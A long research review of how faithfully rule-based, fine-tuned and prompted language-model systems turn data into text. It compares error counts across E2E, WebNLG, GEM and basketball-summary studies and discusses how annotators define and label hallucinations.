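The E2E challenge was a competition based on the E2E restaurant dataset. Dušek and colleagues compared 20 main entries and their own neural baseline, TGen. Five of the entries used templates or other hand-written rules. Crowd workers saw the data when they ranked the texts for overall quality, but not when they ranked them for naturalness.

Puzikov and Gurevych report in *E2E NLG Challenge* that they spent about a month developing a neural generator. They then noticed that most of the human-written descriptions gave the attributes in a similar order, and in about three hours they wrote and debugged the template system that they entered in the challenge. Its template had the form "NAME is a TYPE which serves FOOD food in the PRICE price range", and rules removed the parts for missing attributes and adjusted some of the phrasing.

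The researchers checked 100 outputs from each system. Their neural generator had dropped content 49 times and changed it 4 times, while TGen had dropped content 9 times and changed it 4 times. They found no errors in the template system's texts. But they were judging their own work, and they point out that the templates already reflected their idea of good grammar. Their neural generator may have learned to leave things out because many of the E2E training texts skip attributes.

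Puzikov and Gurevych submitted the template system despite its lower automatic scores. Its BLEU score on the test data was 56.6 out of 100, compared with 66.2 for Slug, the neural system that won the competition. Workers still ranked the template system between second and fourth of the 21 systems for quality, and between fifth and tenth for naturalness.

Slug came first for quality and second or third for naturalness. It generated several candidate sentences and re-ranked them, penalising those that did not mention every attribute. The systems at the bottom of the quality ranking were neural generators without this kind of re-ranking. One of them, Sheff2, came first for naturalness but last or second to last for quality. Its texts were short, and a script that searched for expected phrases found content missing from 94 per cent of them.

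Using templates did not guarantee faithfulness. Two of the other entries, FORGe3 and TR2, extracted their templates automatically from the training texts. The script found content missing from 58 per cent of FORGe3's texts, which Dušek and colleagues attributed to flaws carried over from the training data. The two entries also took the last two places for naturalness and came 15th or 16th for quality. Extracted templates did produce more varied text. TR2's output contained 4,687 different three-word sequences, compared with 143 in the output of Puzikov and Gurevych's system, the fewest of any entry.

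The challenge leaves some doubt about how faithful even the hand-written templates were. The script found no missing or added content in any of Puzikov and Gurevych's texts, but these used so few phrasings that the script could easily recognise them. Crowd workers marked added information in 19 per cent of the same texts, more than for any other system. Nobody checked the workers' annotations, so it is unclear which result to trust.

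The quality ranking can't settle the question either, because it combined faithfulness with grammar and style, and readers may not give lower ratings to texts with content errors. In *An evaluation of template and ML-based generation of user-readable text*, Mahlaza, Keet and colleagues (2021) collected ratings of human-written, template and neural texts from experts and crowd workers. They found no significant association between dropped or hallucinated content in the neural texts and low ratings for naturalness or quality.

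### Counting errors by type of system

By 2024 researchers could add large language models to the comparison. *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems* (Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi, 2024) examined 15 systems on WebNLG. Thirteen had been among the best in a 2020 competition. Three of these were rule-based, and ten were smaller neural systems, mostly fine-tuned versions of the language models T5 and BART. The other two systems were the prompted models GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

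Fifteen annotators each read two texts from each of the 15 systems, for 30 texts per system and 450 in all. They marked the exact words involved in each omission, addition and repetition. Content counted as a repetition if the text expressed it more than once without a reason in the input.

They found 289 omissions, 306 additions and 27 repetitions. The first three rows of the table give the number of errors per input triple.

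| | Rule-based (3 systems) | Smaller neural (10 systems) | Prompted language models (2 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.137 | 0.224 | 0.195 |
| Additions | 0.182 | 0.206 | 0.305 |
| Repetitions | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Average number of errors per system, in 30 texts | 32 | 43 | 48 |

The rule-based systems made the fewest errors on average. The prompted models rarely repeated themselves and omitted less than the smaller neural systems, but they added the most information that wasn't in the data. Two-thirds of GPT-3.5's 39 errors were additions of this kind.

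Two poor systems account for most of the difference between the rule-based and the smaller neural systems. NILC made 86 errors and Huawei's entry made 64. The other eight averaged 35, against 32 for the rule-based systems. OSU Neural NLG, a fine-tuned T5 model, made the fewest errors of any system, with 25, while the best rule-based system made 27. In the 2020 competition, human judges had given the T5 model 90 out of 100 for fluency and the best of the three rule-based systems 82. With only 30 texts each, a difference of two errors could easily be chance, but there is no sign in these results that the T5 model's greater fluency came with more errors.

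The error categories may have put the prompted models at a disadvantage. Huidrom and colleagues had no separate category for a wrong value. Their definitions excluded content that a text tried to express and got wrong, but they instructed annotators in additional notes to mark such cases as both an omission and an addition. This rule also covered small changes of wording, such as "youth team" for "youth club", or a hotel's name without its first two letters. A model that rephrases its input freely could be marked with two errors for a change that few readers would mind. Only one person annotated each text, so the study has no measure of agreement between annotators.

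### Uneven contests

Many of these comparisons set templates against weak neural generators. The 2017 RotoWire networks had to learn to write 300-word reports from a few thousand examples, and they were soon out of date. On the corrected measure, the 2018 planning network got 87.5 per cent of its facts right on the test games, up from 74.8 per cent for the best 2017 network. Neural basketball reports were still poor. *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes a fact-check of texts from three neural systems that found about 20 errors per text and at least seven in each. However, the organisers had deliberately looked for systems that made many errors, because they wanted to test methods of finding them.

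The template systems had the advantage that their developers knew the subject matter in advance. The RotoWire templates could describe only basketball games, and Puzikov and Gurevych wrote theirs after studying descriptions with the same eight attributes as the test data. In the 2019 WebNLG comparison, the developers of UPF-FORGe had known every subject from the start, whereas the neural generators made many of their worst errors on subjects that were new to them. Huidrom and colleagues did test rule-based systems on three subject areas missing from the training data. Omissions per triple were about twice as common on unseen inputs as on seen ones, but these rates combine all 15 systems, so they do not show how well the rule-based ones performed.

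The studies also provide little evidence of how much work it takes to extend a template system. Puzikov and Gurevych covered eight restaurant attributes in three hours, but they did not have to handle the hundreds of records in a box score or choose among them. A fairer comparison would give a developer and a neural generator the same unfamiliar data, limit the developer's hours, and count the errors in both sets of texts.

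## How faithful are current language models to the data they are given?

When the input is only a few facts, prompted language models now seldom get a value wrong, and people have rated the best of them at least as accurate as a system of hand-written rules. The models still add details that are not in the data. The models researchers have tested make many more mistakes on long tables of numbers.

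### Fresh data and the models of 2023

By 2023 the usual test sets had been online for years, so a language model could have been trained on the test inputs and their reference texts. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, avoided this problem by writing a program that downloads new data from public websites. They collected 100 test inputs in each of five areas: weather forecasts, phone specifications, ice hockey results, health statistics over time, and facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph.

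They gave these inputs to three open models with seven billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They instructed the models not to add any information that was missing from the data. A hundred crowd workers then compared the texts with the data and marked words that were incorrect, impossible to check, misleading or faulty in some other way. GPT-4 marked the same texts separately.

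| | Texts with an error, according to crowd workers | Texts with an error, according to GPT-4 | Errors per text, according to crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.6% | 94.0% | 3.18 |
| Mistral | 81.2% | 93.0% | 3.85 |
| Zephyr | 75.6% | 89.4% | 2.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6% | 75.8% | 1.39 |

More than four in five of these errors were contradictions or unsupported additions, and a few were faults of style. The crowd workers and GPT-4 often disagreed about where the errors were. Each marked about a fifth of all words, but only 6 per cent of words were marked by both. Their average error counts for the five areas were much closer, so the overall rates are more reliable than any single mark.

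The kind of error depended on the data. When the hockey team HC Norilsk beat Kristall Saratov 5-1, Llama 2 wrote that Saratov had won "with a final score of 1-5" and had led for the whole game. Given a few facts about the American company Driven Brands, the same model added a founding year, a head office in Charlotte and a list of brands, none of which were in the data. These details may well be true, since the model could have learned them in training. In general, the weather data led mostly to contradictions and the Wikidata facts mostly to additions.

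### Real, swapped and invented facts

A 2024 competition, part of the GEM initiative on evaluating generated text, tested whether systems could report facts that no model had seen before, including false ones. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization* (Mille, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024) describes the inputs, each of which had two to seven triples. Half of the inputs came from the 2020 WebNLG test set. The other half were new facts about people from Wikidata, with 74 relations that do not occur in WebNLG, although 17 of them have a direct equivalent in DBpedia, the knowledge graph behind WebNLG.

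Every input had three versions:

- **Factual:** the original data, such as "Barack Obama, birth year, 1961".
- **Counterfactual:** the same relations with other real people, places or dates swapped in, such as "Lady Gaga, birth year, 1961".
- **Fictional:** the same relations with made-up names and values, such as "Wonyer Lator, birth year, 4397".

A model that has memorized Obama's year of birth could get the factual version right without reading the data carefully. That memory doesn't help with the other two versions and may cause errors.

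The human evaluation appeared in October 2025, in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025). For each system, crowd workers scored 180 English texts in each version of each dataset, from 1 to 7 on four qualities: reporting all the data, reporting only the data, grammar and fluency. In each cell of the table below, the first score is for WebNLG and the second is for the new Wikidata facts.

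| System | Method | No omissions | No additions | Grammar | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDFpyrealb | Hand-written rules only | 5.72 / 5.42 | 5.47 / 5.00 | 4.69 / 4.18 | 4.81 / 4.39 |
| SaarLST | Prompted Mixtral and Command-R | 5.75 / 6.03 | 5.50 / 5.81 | 5.96 / 6.12 | 5.89 / 6.06 |
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | Fine-tuned model for ordering, prompted GPT-4 for wording | 5.33 / none | 5.62 / none | 6.21 / none | 6.12 / none |
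| DipInfo-UniTo | Fine-tuned Mistral, then a prompted Mistral to merge sentences | 5.48 / 5.69 | 5.48 / 5.72 | 5.83 / 5.87 | 5.73 / 5.83 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Fine-tuned Mistral | 5.44 / 5.42 | 5.38 / 5.24 | 5.88 / 5.71 | 5.82 / 5.67 |
| OSU CompLing | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 4.77 / 4.69 | 4.64 / 4.49 | 5.21 / 5.09 | 5.29 / 5.16 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Hand-written rules, then a fine-tuned T5 to rephrase | 4.59 / 4.34 | 4.50 / 4.12 | 5.30 / 4.89 | 5.25 / 4.89 |

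On WebNLG, the rule-based RDFpyrealb was as accurate as the best prompted system, SaarLST, which gave its models similar examples from the training data with each input. The two systems' scores for omissions and additions did not differ significantly. RDFpyrealb also had significantly fewer omissions than the system that used GPT-4. But RDFpyrealb came last for grammar and fluency, more than a point behind SaarLST on both.

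On the Wikidata facts, RDFpyrealb fell behind SaarLST in accuracy too. It builds each sentence around a verb phrase for the relation, so it needs a suitable phrase for every relation. One text in the evaluation, written by a system the organisers do not name, shows what can go wrong. The input listed Marcus Aurelius as a student of Alexander of Cotiaeum and as holding the position of Roman emperor. The text had him supervising Alexander and said that he "plays in Roman emperor". SaarLST scored higher on the Wikidata facts than on WebNLG, perhaps because its language models had been trained on a great deal of Wikipedia text about similar facts.

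Sedoc and colleagues suspect that clumsy wording lowered the accuracy scores crowd workers gave RDFpyrealb, because people who disliked a text's style also tended to give it low marks for content. Scores from four LLM judges, which are language models that rate texts, showed no significant difference in accuracy between RDFpyrealb and SaarLST over all the data. But these scores were also lower for RDFpyrealb on the Wikidata facts, so style probably does not explain the whole drop.

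The scores are also hard to interpret as absolute levels of accuracy. WebNLG's own human-written texts scored only 5.14 for omissions and 5.05 for additions, lower than RDFpyrealb on the same inputs, although human texts had ranked first or close to it in earlier WebNLG competitions. The organisers point out that raters may judge each text relative to the best ones they see, so a text that seemed mediocre in 2024 might not have seemed mediocre in 2020.

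Counterfactual inputs hurt the language models' scores more than the rule-based system's. SaarLST, which uses a language model, scored 5.88 for additions on factual inputs, 5.33 on counterfactual ones and 5.76 on fictional ones. The rule-based RDFpyrealb scored 5.27, 5.19 and 5.25 on the same three types. If raters had disliked reading false statements about real people, RDFpyrealb's score should have fallen about as much. SaarLST's drop is small, however, and *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) examines the effect of disbelieved data more directly.

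DCU-NLG-Small used a T5 model to rephrase the output of its rules more naturally. Its texts were more fluent than RDFpyrealb's but had the lowest accuracy scores of all. The two systems used different sets of rules, so the rephrasing step may not account for the whole difference.

### Newer models on short inputs

The GEM systems used models from 2024 or earlier. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph to Text Generation* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) compared four newer prompted models with two fine-tuned ones. The prompted models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemma-4-31B, IBM's Granite-4.2-30B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra. The fine-tuned models were T5-large, the kind of model that did best in Huidrom and colleagues' error count, and the more recent T5-Gemma2. The study did not test a rule-based system.

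Each prompt contained three examples with similar data. When the only instruction was to generate text from the graph, GPT-5 mini wrote that the footballer Abel Hernandez "is a club for the Uruguay national football team" and added a note suggesting a better phrasing. A longer prompt that explained the format of the triples got rid of such mistakes.

Two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, then compared every text with its input. They answered three questions: whether the data supported every stated fact, whether all names and values were correct, and whether the relations were the right way round. A text failed if the answer to any of these was no. On the 2017 WebNLG test set, with 1,862 inputs, the failure rates were:

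| Judge | Fine-tuned models | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17.5–23.2% | 4.5–9.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.1–16.4% | 2.4–5.3% |

DeepSeek also answered no to all three questions more often for the fine-tuned models. It did so for 146 of T5-large's texts and 198 of T5-Gemma2's, but for no more than 46 from any prompted model. The prompted models also did better on the 2020 version of WebNLG and on DART, a collection that adds facts from Wikipedia tables to WebNLG and E2E data. On BLEU, however, T5-large scored 58.6 on the 2017 test set, ahead of all the prompted models, which scored between 51.9 and 55.5.

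The prompted models' lead looks smaller when people check the output. One of the researchers read the texts that T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra generated for the same 110 inputs, and a second reviewed the disputed cases.

| Texts out of 110 | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Any faithfulness failure | 14 | 9 |
| Wrong relation, name or value | 10 | 0 |
| Unsupported addition | 3 | 9 |
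| Omission | 11 | 1 |

The failures listed by kind for T5-large add up to 13, one short of the stated total. The difference between T5-large's 14 failures and Nemotron-3-Ultra's 9 could easily be chance, but the kinds of error were quite different. T5-large misspelled names, changed values, reversed relations and left facts out. Nemotron-3-Ultra left out only one fact and made none of the other three mistakes, but it added plausible details that the data did not state. Huidrom and colleagues had seen a similar tendency in GPT-3.5.

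The judges flagged only one of the twelve additions in the sample. DeepSeek flagged six of Nemotron-3-Ultra's texts, but only one of those was among the nine that the researchers had marked as failures. GLM flagged two, both wrongly. The judges did much better with T5-large, where each found 11 of the 14 failures.

The low failure rates of the prompted models are therefore mainly evidence that they seldom confuse names, values and relations, and only weak evidence about how often they add information. The hand check suggests that Nemotron-3-Ultra adds something in about 8 per cent of its texts, but it covered only 110 texts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 15 per cent. The check was also not fully independent, because the second researcher could see the judges' explanations. No one hand-checked the other three prompted models.

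Much smaller models can still be unreliable, even when writing short texts. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, the best of the models tested, LLaDA, was faithful in only 47 per cent of 30 hand-checked texts. After fine-tuning, the figure was 27 per cent.

### How errors grow with the number of facts

A text that reports five facts has more chances to go wrong than a text that reports one. The WebNLG results allow a rough test of whether the risk per fact also rises. If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs with one triple, and every further triple carries the same independent risk, it should fail on 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ of inputs with five triples. For T5-large, *p* is 0.046, which gives 1 − 0.954⁵, or 21 per cent. The table compares these estimates with the actual failure rates according to DeepSeek.

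| | One triple | Five triples, estimated | Five triples, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 4.6% | 21.0% | 30.9% |
| T5-Gemma2 | 4.6% | 21.0% | 40.0% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.7% | 17.2% | 11.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2.6% | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.0% | 9.6% | 5.3% |

The fine-tuned models failed more often than estimated, so their risk per fact seems to have grown with the size of the input. The prompted models failed about as often as estimated, or less. The two groups differed more sharply in omissions. T5-large left out a triple in 0.9 per cent of texts generated from one triple and 34.3 per cent of those generated from five. The prompted models did so in 5.3 to 6.8 per cent of texts generated from five triples.

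These figures cover only the errors the judge could detect, so the rate of unsupported additions may grow differently. The test inputs were also very small. Only 45 had more than five triples, whereas a basketball box score has hundreds of records.

### Long tables and numbers

Longer inputs do not always lead to more errors. Kasner and Dušek tested five areas whose inputs differ greatly in length, according to the token counts in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*. The other columns average the crowd workers' results for the three open models.

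| Data | Average input length (tokens) | Errors per text | Errors per 100 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts | 122 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Ice hockey | 335 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Phone specifications | 1,280 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Weather | 3,294 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| Health statistics | 3,742 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The weather texts had the most errors, but they were also the longest. Relative to the length of the text, the models made about as many errors when given a handful of Wikidata facts as when given health statistics thirty times as long. They did best on phone specifications, perhaps because a phone has only one value for each labelled feature. A five-day weather forecast has many temperatures and wind speeds distinguished only by time, and a model summarizing it has to find the highest and lowest.

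*Input Matters* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2025) tests newer models on a harder task, summarising basketball games from play-by-play records. These records list every shot, foul and rebound in order, with more than 450 rows per game. The researchers gave two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the records of 30 professional games from December 2024 and January 2025, each in three formats. Both models were released before these games took place, so their training data could not have included reports of them. The researchers marked the errors in all 180 summaries by hand.

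| Input format | Length (tokens) | Llama: errors per 100 words | Qwen: errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descriptions of each play | 13,000 | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table with one row per play | 28,000 | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON with a label for every value | 70,000–80,000 | 2.17 | 2.14 |

The longest format, JSON, led to the fewest errors. It labels the player, type of shot, outcome and running score separately for every play, so the model does not have to work these out from a phrase. Clear organisation seems to matter more here than the number of tokens. The comparison does not isolate length completely, because all three formats describe the same game. A longer game, or a whole season, might still cause more errors in any format.

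Even with JSON, two errors per 100 words comes to around ten in a typical summary. Common errors included wrong numbers, wrong names and wrong descriptions of events, such as a layup described as a pair of free throws, or a shot described as tying the game when the score shows otherwise. The count also includes opinions such as "classic match", which are less serious, but these were only a small part of the total.

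Models also misread tables when answering questions about them. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, misquoted or misused table data in 5.7 to 46.0 per cent of cases. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family, but Llama4-Scout, a larger model without such reasoning, had an error rate of 46.5 per cent. Some mistakes occurred in intermediate steps and did not change the final answer, so these rates may be higher than the share of wrong answers. Claims about a whole table, such as "most regions grew", need a different kind of check. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) uses short programs for this.

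### Are templates still more accurate?

For short inputs with familiar relations, language models have largely closed the gap in accuracy with rule-based systems. In the GEM ratings, the best prompted system was as accurate as the rules and wrote far more fluently. It was also more accurate on new relations, whereas in the 2019 WebNLG comparison rules had been the safer choice for unfamiliar subjects. Nemotron-3-Ultra had no wrong relations, names or values in 110 texts. Its true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3 per cent, but even then rules could be only slightly more accurate.

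Rule-based systems may still be better at avoiding additions. A template with accurate wording cannot add a detail that isn't in the data, whereas Nemotron-3-Ultra did so in nine of 110 texts. None of these studies compared the two approaches directly by having people check rule-based texts and the new models' texts for the same inputs. The GEM workers' ratings cannot settle the question because the workers may have confused accuracy with style.

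For long numerical data, the evidence still favours templates, but it is indirect. The template system of 2017 made about 0.3 errors per basketball report in the facts that a program could check, plus two invented fixtures. The two 70-billion-parameter models made around ten errors per summary with their best input format. The template system had an easier job because its box scores already contained each player's totals, which the models had to work out from play-by-play records. Its reports were also much more limited and didn't describe how the game unfolded. A developer could write a program to add up the plays and fill in templates, but describing a comeback or a decisive run of points would take many more rules. A language model might reduce the work by writing those rules.

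None of these tests included the strongest models of 2026. The October 2026 benchmark used GPT-5 mini instead of a larger OpenAI model, and it ran the prompted models with little or no reasoning. The basketball study used models from 2024. A newer model that calculated the totals with a program before writing might make far fewer numerical errors, so the figure of ten per summary does not establish a limit on what current models can do.

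## Do people agree on what counts as a hallucination?

People usually agree that a wrong name or number is an error. They agree less about vague words, likely inferences and true statements that mislead. Which errors they count also depends heavily on the instructions they are given.

Counts of errors in human-written RotoWire summaries vary widely between studies. Crowd workers found 0.70 errors per sentence in Wiseman and colleagues' study, but only 0.28 in Puduppully and colleagues' study. In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, by Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), carefully selected annotators checked 556 sentences and found 63 errors, or 0.11 per sentence, not counting statements they couldn't check. The three groups read summaries of different games, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. Researchers test automatic measures of faithfulness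 against human labels like these, so faulty labels make those tests less reliable.

### Classifications that conflict

In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), van Deemter compares three ways of classifying errors in data-to-text generation. The first is a logical test, under which a text contains a hallucination if it does not follow from the source, and an omission if the source does not follow from the text.

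*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls contradictions of the source data "intrinsic" hallucinations and unsupported additions "extrinsic" ones. For example, giving a team's win-loss record as 18-4 when the data list five losses is an intrinsic hallucination. Thomson and Reiter's categories for basketball stories sort errors by what is wrong, such as a name or a number.

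Van Deemter applies all three to a source that describes an Italian restaurant with low prices.

| Text | Logical test | Intrinsic or extrinsic | Basketball categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Italian restaurant | Omission | No category | No category |
| An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant | Hallucination | Extrinsic | Wrong word |
| A vegetarian restaurant | Hallucination and omission | Extrinsic | Wrong word |
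| An affordable Norwegian restaurant | Hallucination and omission | Intrinsic | No clear category |

The logical test gives the same result for the last two texts, although "Norwegian" conflicts with the data and "vegetarian" might not, since a vegetarian restaurant can also be Italian. The intrinsic-extrinsic scheme gives the middle two texts the same label, although one of them also leaves out the cuisine and the price. Even van Deemter is unsure how to apply the basketball categories, and notes that "Norwegian" might count as a wrong name.

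### Seven logical categories

Van Deemter proposes combining the first two schemes. The annotator asks whether the text follows from the source and whether the source follows from the text. If neither follows, the annotator also asks whether they contradict each other. Two more categories cover texts that are true whatever happened and texts that contradict themselves.

In the table below, S is the source, T is the text, and S ⊨ T means T follows from S. The examples use the invented game, in which North beat South 103-95, Reyes had 27 points and 5 rebounds for North, and Okoro had 23 points and 17 rebounds for South.

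| Category | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Well matched | S ⊨ T and T ⊨ S | A text that gives the score and all four player figures |
| 1a. Too weak | Only S ⊨ T | North beat South 103-95. |
| 1b. Empty | Only S ⊨ T, and T is always true | Reyes had 5 rebounds or he did not. |
| 2a. Too strong | Only T ⊨ S | The complete text, with "before a home crowd" added |
| 2b. Self-contradictory | Only T ⊨ S, and T is never true | North won and did not win. |
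| 3a. Independent | Neither follows, and S and T are compatible | North beat South 103-95 before a home crowd. |
| 3b. Contradictory | Neither follows, and S rules out T | Reyes had 7 rebounds. |

Category 2b looks odd because its example does not mention the players. In classical logic, however, everything follows from a contradiction, including the source.

The example for 3a adds a crowd and leaves out the players, so it is both too strong and incomplete. The flawed description from the start, "North beat South 103-95. Reyes led with 27 points and 7 rebounds before a home crowd", belongs in 3b, but that label doesn't show that the text adds a home crowd and omits Okoro. Changing "led with" to "had" and correcting the 7 to 5 moves the text to 3a. Deleting the crowd then moves it to 1a.

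A developer therefore learns little about a long text from a single label. Van Deemter accepts that the scheme does not measure how much a text adds or omits. He also says it applies in full only when a text should express everything in its input, as in WebNLG. A good basketball report leaves out most of the box score, so at best it would count as "too weak". Annotators could label each statement separately, but they would still need another way to judge omissions.

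In *A Logic-Based Approach to Hallucinations in Data-to-Text NLG*, Calò, Mahamood and colleagues (2026), including van Deemter, tested whether people and language models could apply the seven categories to two kinds of data. The tests included English sentences generated from logical formulae. The researchers concluded that the framework was usable, but results varied considerably between the two kinds of data, and the models' judgments differed from people's. In the doctoral thesis *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* (2026), which covers this work, Calò describes people's accuracy as "low to modest" and sees more potential in the models.

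Clear definitions were evidently not enough to make people's labels accurate. This is probably partly because each label depends on the whole text, so an annotator who overlooks one missing fact will label a 3a text as 2a.

Van Deemter described another difficulty in an earlier pilot study of advertisements. Some texts added information that was not in the data but was very probably true, and it was unclear whether this counted as hallucination. The researchers also encouraged annotators to ignore claims such as "amazing atmosphere", because they were hard to prove false.

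### Marking errors in basketball stories

In Thomson and colleagues' method, annotators mark the words that are wrong. Each annotator reads a summary of about 300 words, looks up the game on a statistics website, and assigns every error to one of six categories. The examples here again refer to the invented game.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | "Okoro had 27 points and 5 rebounds", which were Reyes's figures |
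| Number | "Reyes had 7 rebounds" |
| Word | "North lost 103-95" |
| Context | "Reyes scored 27 points for North. Okoro added 23", which suggests that Okoro also played for North |
| Not checkable | "Reyes had been dreaming of this win" |
| Other | "Reyes rebounded the 103-95 into a lead of the win" |

The researchers recruited crowd workers who had a US bachelor's degree and a good record on the platform, and who had passed a test exercise. Three workers checked each text, at a total cost of about US$30 per text. A researcher then compared their annotations and kept the errors that at least two workers had found.

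The annotation produced a list of 1,836 errors in 90 texts from three neural systems. For 1,040 of them, all three annotators marked exactly the same words and chose the same category. Four people checked the other 796. All four confirmed 88 per cent of these as errors, and three of the four confirmed another 7 per cent. If the 1,040 unchecked errors were all valid, 98 per cent of the list was correct. But three of the four checkers had also made the original annotations, and confirming an error is easier than finding one.

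Individual annotators found between 82 and 87 per cent of the confirmed errors, and any two together found at least 96 per cent. The true shares are probably lower, because the confirmed list leaves out errors that only one annotator noticed. A study with one annotator per text, like Huidrom and colleagues' comparison of 15 systems, probably misses many errors.

Annotators can agree that a sentence is wrong but disagree about how many errors it contains. "Reyes had 23 points and 17 rebounds" could have one wrong name or two wrong numbers. Thomson and colleagues told annotators to choose the reading with fewer errors, but this is not always easy. When one sentence mixed up the players Lou Williams and Goran Dragić, one annotator took it to be about Dragić and marked seven errors, while another took it to be about Williams and marked nine.

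The researchers used almost the same method on 40 human-written summaries. They expected few errors, so they planted 355 to keep the annotators alert, and 94 per cent of these were found by at least two annotators. The writers themselves made 1.6 errors per text on average, compared with 16 to 23 for the neural systems, again leaving out uncheckable statements. One writer reversed two digits and gave a player 43 minutes instead of 34. Another error was calling a player's 28 points a "game-high" when an opponent had scored 36.

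The human-written texts also contained an average of 3.25 uncheckable statements each, about three times as many as the neural texts. The human writers had information beyond the box score, but the neural systems did not, and Thomson and colleagues found that the systems' uncheckable statements were almost always false. The "uncheckable" label can therefore cover both background knowledge and invention.

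### What studies report about their labels

Few studies describe their labelling in this much detail. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024, nine of them on data-to-text generation. Eighteen did not provide their annotation guidelines, and 41 did not explain how they checked annotation quality. Only six included examples in their guidelines.

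Twenty-seven of the evaluations reported no measure of agreement between annotators, although a chart in the same survey shows 20. Among those that reported it, agreement was high in 20, medium in 15 and low in only two. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers with poor agreement may have chosen not to report it. Published figures may therefore make hallucination seem easier to label than it is.

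Five evaluations did not define hallucination, and in 11 it was unclear what the annotators had compared the text with. Some definitions were also hard to apply. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) criticises a definition used in a competition on detecting hallucinations. The definition covered any answer "more specific than it should be", and annotators can reasonably disagree about how specific that is.

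### Accurate facts that mislead

A text can give a reader a false belief even if every fact in it is correct. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a basketball summary that says Marc Gasol scored 18 points, "leading the Grizzlies", and then that Isaiah Thomas added 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but he played for the other team, and a reader could wrongly conclude that he played for the Grizzlies.

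Reiter argues that any statement that leads readers to believe something false should count as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. Thomson and colleagues call such cases context errors. An annotator using van Deemter's scheme could catch them only by considering what a reader would infer as well as what the sentence states.

Omissions can mislead too. Van Deemter gives the example of a weather forecast that doesn't mention an approaching hurricane, so listeners assume that none is coming. But a basketball report that leaves out a reserve player's two points misleads nobody, so annotators need to know what readers expect a text to include.

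### Rounding, judgement and inference

Rounding is easy to label when the wording makes its limits clear. If the table gives North 103 points, "North scored more than 100 points" is correct and "North scored exactly 100 points" is wrong. Most readers should accept "about 100", but people could disagree about how much error "about" allows. Two errors of the same size can also differ in seriousness if one crosses a threshold. Thomson and colleagues note that if a player had 9 rebounds, reporting 10 could be worse than reporting 8, because 10 counts towards a double-double, which means reaching double figures in exactly two of five statistics: points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks.

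Words such as "dominated" have no agreed threshold, so readers might disagree about whether "North dominated South" is accurate after an eight-point win. Even technical terms can be disputed. Thomson and colleagues' annotators disagreed about a sentence crediting a team's "frontcourt" because some thought the word meant two players and others thought it meant three. A glossary did not always help, since people who thought they knew the word might not look it up. Setting the threshold in advance is more effective. The template system for the invented game, for example, used "routed" only for margins of at least 20 points.

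Inferences from common knowledge are harder to classify because they are often right. If the data show only that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home, the game was probably in Memphis, but teams occasionally play "home" games elsewhere. Thomson and colleagues count "in Memphis" as an error only if the game took place somewhere else. They think good summaries should include likely inferences, and that annotators can more easily check what happened than work out what information a system had. If the standard is faithfulness to the table, however, "in Memphis" is an unsupported addition even when it is true.

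Specialist knowledge can hide similar gaps. The invented table gives Okoro 23 points and 17 rebounds but has no column for assists. If he also had ten assists, he had a triple-double, so the table doesn't fully support calling his game a double-double, as anyone who knows basketball would be tempted to do.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that researchers state what they treat as true and what should happen when sources conflict. This would settle whether to check the Memphis example against the table or the actual game, but not what "dominated" means.

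Causal claims are also hard to judge. A box score can confirm that Reyes scored 27 points and that North won, but not that North won because of Reyes. "Reyes scored 27 points as North beat South" only hints at a connection, and annotators may disagree on whether it makes a causal claim. Such explanations are common in sports reports. Thomson and colleagues print a human-written summary that credits the Charlotte Hornets' victory to their defence. Their list of the summary's errors includes a claim that the other team's shooting was "ice cold", but not this explanation, perhaps because the annotators found it plausible.

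### Which labels are reliable

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

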